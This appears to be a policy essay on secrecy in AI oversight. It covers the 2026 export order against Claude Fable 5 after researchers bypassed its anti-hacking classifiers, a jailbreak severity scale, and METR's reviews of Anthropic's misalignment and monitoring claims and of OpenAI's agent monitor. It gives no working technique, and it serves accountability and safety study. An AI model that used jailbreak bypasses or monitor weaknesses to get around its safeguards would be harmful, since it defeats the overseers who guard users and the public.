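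The change Khanna described may have begun before the executive order. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation tested for propaganda, but its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 covered only capability and cost. Whatever the reason for the omission, the argument about hackers cannot justify it, because telling people that a chatbot repeats a government's propaganda doesn't help anyone break into a computer.

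More than two dozen organisations from the left and right called for the release of the White House's AI framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. She argued that this oversight belonged "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan.

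Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposed keeping the benchmarks classified but having outsiders check them. Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. For the outside checks, Liu suggested federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and part of the research organisation MITRE. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

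This would probably make the tests more accurate, but the proposed centres would not be fully independent, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. As borrowed experts, they would also be bound by the same classification rules, so the public would learn little from their work. Liu's other proposal, that NIST publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner, would do more for outsiders. A small security firm or hospital network could then check whether it was eligible without seeing any test results.

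### Britain's institute still publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests companies' models by voluntary agreement, and it publishes results for named American and Chinese models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers an Anthropic model whose release the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. The model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles; no model had solved any at that level before April 2025. It was also the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

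In July 2026 AISI published results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It described the kinds of test it used, which ranged from narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty to long attacks on simulated networks. It also released some results from internal testing in 2025, so some of its findings become public only after a delay.

In early 2024, AISI announced that it would keep the details of its methods confidential, to stop anyone from manipulating the tests, and would publish only some of its results. It leaves out companies' proprietary information and anything that could harm national security. It publishes how far a model got through a simulated attack, but not the full set of tasks or a record of every command the model used.

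Even these limited results help readers interpret other assessments. Claude Mythos Preview reached step 22 of The Last Ones on average, and the older Opus 4.6 reached step 16. Kimi K3 reached step 17 in the joint assessment, which places it just above Opus 4.6 if the test conditions were similar. Readers can't make that comparison using the joint assessment's average for unnamed American models.

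The British example shows that a government can publish scores on hacking ability and still persuade companies to share unreleased models. Companies can refuse, however. Anthropic declined to submit one model to AISI in September 2026, and a company worried about publicity could do the same. The American government has more influence over the companies, most of which are based in the US, so it may be better placed than Britain to insist on publishing a summary.

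## Export control and the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

Companies could decline to join the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models, but export control is mandatory. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a weakness in one model's safeguards. The public could read neither the order nor the researchers' report.

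### Public limits, private files

The Commerce Department publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology because exporters can obey a technical limit only if they know what it is. One limit for AI chips is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,992, which is over the limit. Anyone with the chip's specifications can calculate its score, but officials can keep secret the intelligence and internal analysis they used to choose the limit.

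In January 2025 the Biden administration published a comparable limit for AI, covering the unreleased weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration chose not to enforce that rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A developer therefore had no enforced public limit to check its model against in June 2026.

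Files on individual exports are confidential. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Commerce Department to withhold information about licence applications unless the commerce secretary decided that releasing it was "in the national interest". The D.C. Circuit quoted this rule in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), an appeal over a public records request. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has essentially the same rule. In an earlier case published by Justia, the department refused even to name licence holders, arguing that companies had supplied the information in confidence and that the names could reveal something useful to competitors.

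The department also takes advice from technical committees whose members come largely from industry. Members need security clearances, so officials can show them classified material, and the committees hold some meetings in private. The members know the products well, but many work for companies that sell them. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist on the information systems committee, became the main outside witness in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, though at Anthropic's request rather than the department's.

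Officials can impose a licence requirement on a company at once by sending it a private letter, known as an is-informed letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that this avoids the delay of publishing a proposed rule and collecting comments. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It does not publish them, although a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Until one does, a competitor making a similar product may learn of the restriction only if the recipient announces it or someone leaks the letter.

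### What Congress now receives

A law that Trump signed on August 19, 2025 gives Congress more information from the licence files. The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires annual reports to certain congressional committees, with the first due within a year. The reports cover requests to send controlled items to "covered entities" in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, according to the law firm Thompson Hine SmarTrade (2025). PolicySoup's *H.R. 1316 (119th) Bill Overview* also lists end-use checks, in which officials confirm that a buyer is using an item as promised.

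These reports could help a committee notice, for example, that the department was approving most sales to a particular Chinese company. But they would be of little use in a case like Anthropic's. The June order applied to all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, and it began with a letter from the department rather than an application from a company. The law covers how officials decide on licences, so it does not require them to explain to Congress why they demanded one.

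### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that could help with hacking.

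Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of these safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and provides it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took security concerns to senior officials that week, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it had first contacted Anthropic.

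Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as exporting it, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time and disabled both models worldwide that night.

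Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is a power to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

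Both uses were legally doubtful. Customers use a model such as Fable 5 over the internet and never receive a copy. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. Rozenshtein still found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and thought much depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked.

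Lutnick's letter did not help with that question. It cited foreign military intelligence as the danger, but Anthropic said it contained no specific details of the security concern. The government did not publish the letter, and the public learned of the military-intelligence reason only when reporters obtained a copy three days later.

### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", gave the fullest early defence of the order in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking ability of Mythos. In the words Rozenshtein quotes, the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks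 said that Amodei refused and that officials then issued the order "reluctantly".

Anthropic considered the finding minor. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few simple, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, despite thousands of hours of attempts by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others.

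The main question was how much of the underlying model's ability the technique released. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Sacks's alarm was reasonable if the technique gave the public access to that ability. But if people could already get the same results from cheaper models, the shutdown did little to hold back attackers and deprived defenders of a useful tool.

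The two sides also disagreed about what had happened before the order against Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. But officials seemed to accuse the company of releasing it without explicit approval and disregarding Executive Order 14409, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. That accusation would be odd, because the executive order had created only a voluntary review.

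### Why outsiders could not judge

A specialist would have needed Amazon's report and a chance to repeat its tests to decide between these accounts. The report was private, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 18 days, so during that time even someone who knew the technique could only try it on other models.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the firm's founder, Moussouris, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She sided with Anthropic and said the researchers had used software with flaws that were already known or that they had planted. By contrast, Mayer Brown summarised press reports that the bypass gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws. Moussouris had better evidence than the press, but Anthropic had chosen her and shown her the report, so her review could not settle the matter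 for anyone who distrusted the company.

According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her had inflamed the dispute. If so, seeking a second opinion counted against the company, even though she was already advising the Commerce Department.

About 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report. They argued from what they knew of other models, which they said could review code for security flaws in much the same way. That was a reasonable argument against treating Fable 5 as unique, but they had not checked Amazon's findings.

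The missing technical evidence mattered more because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind it, CyberScoop reported. Some officials' hostility toward the company proves little about whether the flaw was serious, but without the technical evidence, readers had little else to judge by.

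Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for that evidence on June 18. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick to explain the technical tests behind the order and identify the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators involved. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction removed. They offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary and requested an answer by June 26. No answer has become public.

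A court might have obtained some of the evidence. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion mainly wanted its model back and dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on the department's evidence or legal powers. In the Toyota litigation, by contrast, injured drivers had a reason to keep suing long after NASA finished its work.

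### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted the partners' and Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. He wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, since the approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

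The administration lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In a public statement that gave no technical finding, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic published much more. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which is more serious than finding the flaw. The company's first statement had left this out. Anthropic then reported testing other models on the same tasks.

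| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests | What Anthropic found when it tested other models |
|---|---|
| Identified several software flaws | Many less capable models could identify them too, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 |
| Wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw | All eight models it tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 |

These results support Anthropic's claim that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because finding easy flaws doesn't show whether the same bypass would have let Fable 5 find difficult ones. Anthropic said the technique did not expose any ability unique to Mythos, but it did not publish the supporting tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

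Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier wrongly flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. The public cannot tell whether the extra protection was worth the additional false flags, because that depends on how dangerous the original weakness was.

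According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the most important independent judgement in the case, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. CAISI may have meant that the safeguards were strong overall despite one gap, or may have had reservations that Anthropic did not mention. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports shortly before the order. Even a one-page summary from CAISI would have shown whether the department's own testers thought the order was necessary.

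### A finding that nobody else could test

In most of the earlier cases, secrecy delayed or weakened outside scrutiny of an official conclusion. Here, it allowed a product to be taken away from its users because of a private finding that no one independent had yet checked in public. Anthropic had a model on sale on Tuesday and was ordered to restrict it on Friday. By comparison, NASA spent months on Toyota's software, and the European Commission normally has to give an AI developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

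The government had not publicly appointed Amazon to examine Fable 5, so the usual checks on an outside expert did not apply. Nobody had set the questions or published a declaration of interests. Amazon had conflicting interests, because it had invested in Anthropic but also sold its own AI models. Its researchers may still have been right, and a company that finds a dangerous flaw should report it. But without those checks, officials needed a second team to repeat the work, and they have not said whether one did so before June 12.

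Anthropic could respond on the day of the order only because it had seen a report that it believed the order was based on. Until then, the company said, the government had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw. Without the report, a developer could have said little more than that it knew of no serious weakness, and its engineers would have had to guess what to repair until officials shared the evidence. The order also made repairs harder. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on a model's weights could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the problems that worried the government.

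The department never stated the standard it had applied, so other developers could not tell how to avoid a similar order. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models, but nobody could test that claim without knowing the standard. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners. Companies may have become more cautious without knowing which risk they were supposed to avoid.

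Mayer Brown suggested that once officials know which abilities worry them, they could make the rule clearer by publishing a limit under a category the department uses for newly controlled items. They could keep their test questions secret, as they can with the analysis behind the chip limits. A limit on hacking ability would be harder to apply than the one for chips, because a developer can't calculate a model's score from its specifications. But a company could at least ask the government to test its model against the limit before launch, instead of finding out afterwards.

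### Did the danger require speed and secrecy?

The argument for acting quickly is strong. Officials may have believed that anyone with an account could turn Fable 5 into a powerful hacking tool. If so, they could not reasonably have left it on sale during months of public consultation. They also had good reason to keep the technique secret, since publishing it before Anthropic had a fix would have helped attackers. For the same reason, security researchers commonly report flaws in ordinary software privately to the manufacturer and publish them only after a fix.

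But that practice depends on giving the manufacturer the evidence. By Anthropic's account, the government had described the flaw to it only verbally when the order arrived. The company then spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report and evidence with officials, but both models were already off. Officials could also have told the public how serious they thought the finding was without revealing how to reproduce it. For example, they could have said whether the flaws were new and whether they had tried the same tasks on other models, which would have given an attacker almost no useful information.

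The need for secrecy also fell once both models were off, because nobody could use the technique on Fable 5. The shutdown also gave a second team time to check Amazon's work. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Fable 5's safeguards, and the department had advisers with security clearances. Moussouris published a description of the technique during the shutdown, so there is a real risk that an outside reviewer will reveal too much. A confidentiality agreement that expired after the repair could have reduced that risk.

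The danger could have justified a short emergency restriction if officials had evidence as alarming as Sacks suggested. It did not justify 18 days without a public explanation, and it justifies silence even less after July 1, by which time Anthropic had blocked the technique and published its own account.

Anthropic has since opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale that rates a jailbreak's severity from 0 to 4, based on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and discover.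 A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would presumably score 0, while Sacks's "cyber weapon" would score near the top. The scale gives both sides the same terms for describing severity, but they would still need someone independent to test the jailbreak.

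## Outside reviewers with access to company secrets: METR and structured access

No expert trusted by both sides publicly examined Amazon's evidence against Claude Fable 5. AI companies have begun to let a few outside organisations do this kind of work on their premises. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of frontier models. METR conducted the six-day inquiry at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack. In October and November 2026, it published reviews of Anthropic that drew on non-public documents and data.

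METR has no legal power over the companies it reviews, and no authority commissioned its work on Anthropic. But like the borrowed experts in the earlier cases, it could see the company's secrets and had to work out how much it could tell everyone else.

### Studying a system without taking it away

In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them remotely, under restrictions that users cannot remove by altering or reverse-engineering the models. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over how people use it, while one that keeps the model private also blocks harmless uses. Auditors can also work through structured access, studying a model or its data under set technical and legal limits without receiving a copy.

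The simplest form of structured access is a remote query, which the company can limit and record. For source code and internal documents, a company can let reviewers examine them in a secure room, as Toyota did for NASA in Torrance. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that can run a program on data the machine's operator cannot read. Other software sits between the researcher and the data and releases only answers that the data's owner has approved.

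OpenMined, CAISI's research partner, makes PySyft, which is software of that last kind. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* (privacy-enhancing technologies) describes a 2023 pilot with the Christchurch Call, a coalition formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. Outside researchers wanted to study the effects of social media algorithms, and the useful evidence was a platform's private record of which videos it had shown users.

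Suppose a researcher in such a project wants to know what percentage of views of violent videos came from recommendations. The researcher sends the question to the platform remotely. The platform's staff approve it after checking that the answer would not expose anyone's viewing history or a trade secret. The software runs the calculation on the platform's data and returns the percentage. The researcher never sees the underlying records, so the platform needs much less legal review than if it handed them over.

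OpenMined also ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, that let them run an evaluation while the institute kept its biology dataset private and Anthropic kept its model's weights private. The European Commission worries that developers will retain the questions from its private tests, so it could use a similar arrangement.

OpenMined concludes that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. That is fair for narrow questions but too strong for an open-ended investigation, because the owner still approves each question and can refuse an awkward one. The researcher also has to know what to ask. Michael Barr's team learned about Task X by reading Toyota's code for months, and it is hard to see how anyone could have requested that finding in advance. Someone also has to check what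 data the company loaded into the system, because a correct calculation on incomplete data still gives a wrong answer.

### October 2026: a review of one document

METR's reviews of Anthropic were much more open-ended. The first of two concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It reasoned that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong abilities that testers had missed, that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that if a model misbehaved only in certain situations, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

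Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering their conclusions.

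The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

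Anthropic's public version and METR's full review are both available, so anyone can follow the argument and see where the reviewers thought it failed. Readers can also conclude that a reassurance based on the models' limited ability will stop holding as the models improve. But they cannot judge the monitoring examples, and even the reviewers, who knew only what the company had chosen to write down for internal use, could not compare Anthropic's account with its raw logs.

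METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI could automate research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report's evidence established this. Its agreement rested partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as negative, a small mistake that a reader with only the summary could not have caught.

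Checking a company's evidence is different from checking what the company leaves out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare them. The report METR reviewed in May 2026 relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence.

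### November 2026: eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its next assessment, METR asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI itself. This matters because an AI system that speeds up AI research could shorten the time companies and governments have to deal with each new danger.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements. The work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did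 not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR dated each one partly by when most employees could start using it.

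Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

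METR weighed these figures with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. At those rates, a year would bring as much progress as about 16 or 36 months did before.

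The interviews helped explain the change. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried many more. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these estimates little weight, since working faster doesn't make experiments succeed or shorten training runs. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

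### What Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" in reaching them. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

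Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers go faster. According to an Associated Press report quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercially sensitive details. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

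The reason is plausible, since evidence about why a company's research has sped up is informative partly because it shows how to speed up research. Anthropic had the same difficulty when its Mythos Preview model made an unusually large jump in ability. It attributed the jump to human researchers and called its interviews with them its most direct evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as also calling this evidence "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". Nothing was redacted from the October review, although Anthropic had stronger rights over it, perhaps because a criticism of a safety argument gives competitors much less to copy.

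Someone who uses only released models can still argue that Anthropic made one large jump and otherwise kept its old pace. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the internal models' scores rule that out. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that keeps building better AI.) Outsiders cannot rerun the tests because they have never had those models. But the secret evidence does not seem to have narrowed the estimate of speed very much. Outsiders can see that the benchmark estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's range after reading everything was about 1.3 to 3.

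The redaction mattered more for understanding what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. METR saw no obstacle that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. A government deciding how soon to act would want to read that analysis.

### Two versions of one sentence

The private files also showed that Anthropic had sounded more certain in public than in private. The public version of its August report described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

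The difference is numerically small, but it matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and said it was not relying on observations of current ones.

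This is the best evidence that METR's access was worth having. Without it, no outsider could have compared the two wordings. Fear of helping competitors does not explain why the public version sounded more certain, because a rival gains nothing from learning that Anthropic was unsure.

### Should auditors publish only their conclusions?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, three of them from METR, would make this kind of review routine. It holds that many details about frontier models should stay confidential, and that only an expert could interpret them anyway. Auditors would therefore see the secrets and publish conclusions that others could rely on, as financial auditors do. Company boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

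The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors would take less for granted at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to conduct an audit at either of these two levels.

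METR's October review looks like AAL-1 at most, since it depended on one document that Anthropic wrote. The November assessment had access closer to AAL-2, but it covered a single question and still used the company's own test scores. The levels would help readers here, because someone who saw only that METR "agreed risk was low" might give the October review far more weight than its three reviewers did.

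The paper also recommends that each finding state its assumptions and expire once they no longer hold, because a company can change its model within days. It proposes a nonprofit body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI is not ready for audits of this kind. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and readers could tell a tough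 evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra's example is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but Cotra thinks it gives a careful reader nearly as good a basis for judgement as its investigators had.

The November assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short of that standard. Cotra wanted rivals to learn from the evidence, while Anthropic redacted it to prevent that. Both positions can be right, because a company can show rivals how to catch a dangerous model without showing them how to train a stronger one. The problem is that Anthropic alone decided which passages described which kind of method.

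Cotra has the stronger argument about conclusions, at least for now. A financial auditor's opinion can substitute for the accounts because auditors apply established rules, and two competent firms would usually reach similar answers. METR's staff did not all agree on the main finding, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, so a published conclusion on a question like that is one group's opinion, however careful.

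If a question is narrow and has an agreed test, such as whether a company's public statement matches its private one, a trustworthy reviewer's answer can largely replace the documents. The November conclusion is somewhat more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. It gives officials good reason to ask Anthropic for the evidence, but it isn't strong enough to justify writing a figure of two, or METR's guess of 80%, into a law or a forecast.

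### How independent is METR?

Readers who must rely on METR's judgement need to know whether it is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

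METR disclosed in the November assessment that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help, but METR still has an incentive to stay on good terms with the company it reviews. Gyges is right that this makes METR a poor substitute for a regulator, but its reviews still have some value, since it has repeatedly told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate.

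In October, after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Having more evaluators would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by relying on a single friendly one, unless it chose them all because they were friendly.

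### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

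The three disputed that account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

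Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. Both may be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule against sharing certain information, and an employee who works with an outside evaluator can break it while trying to answer a reasonable question. OpenAI has worked closely with METR in other respects. Earlier in the year, it let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and they found some, as Bot Mutiny reported.

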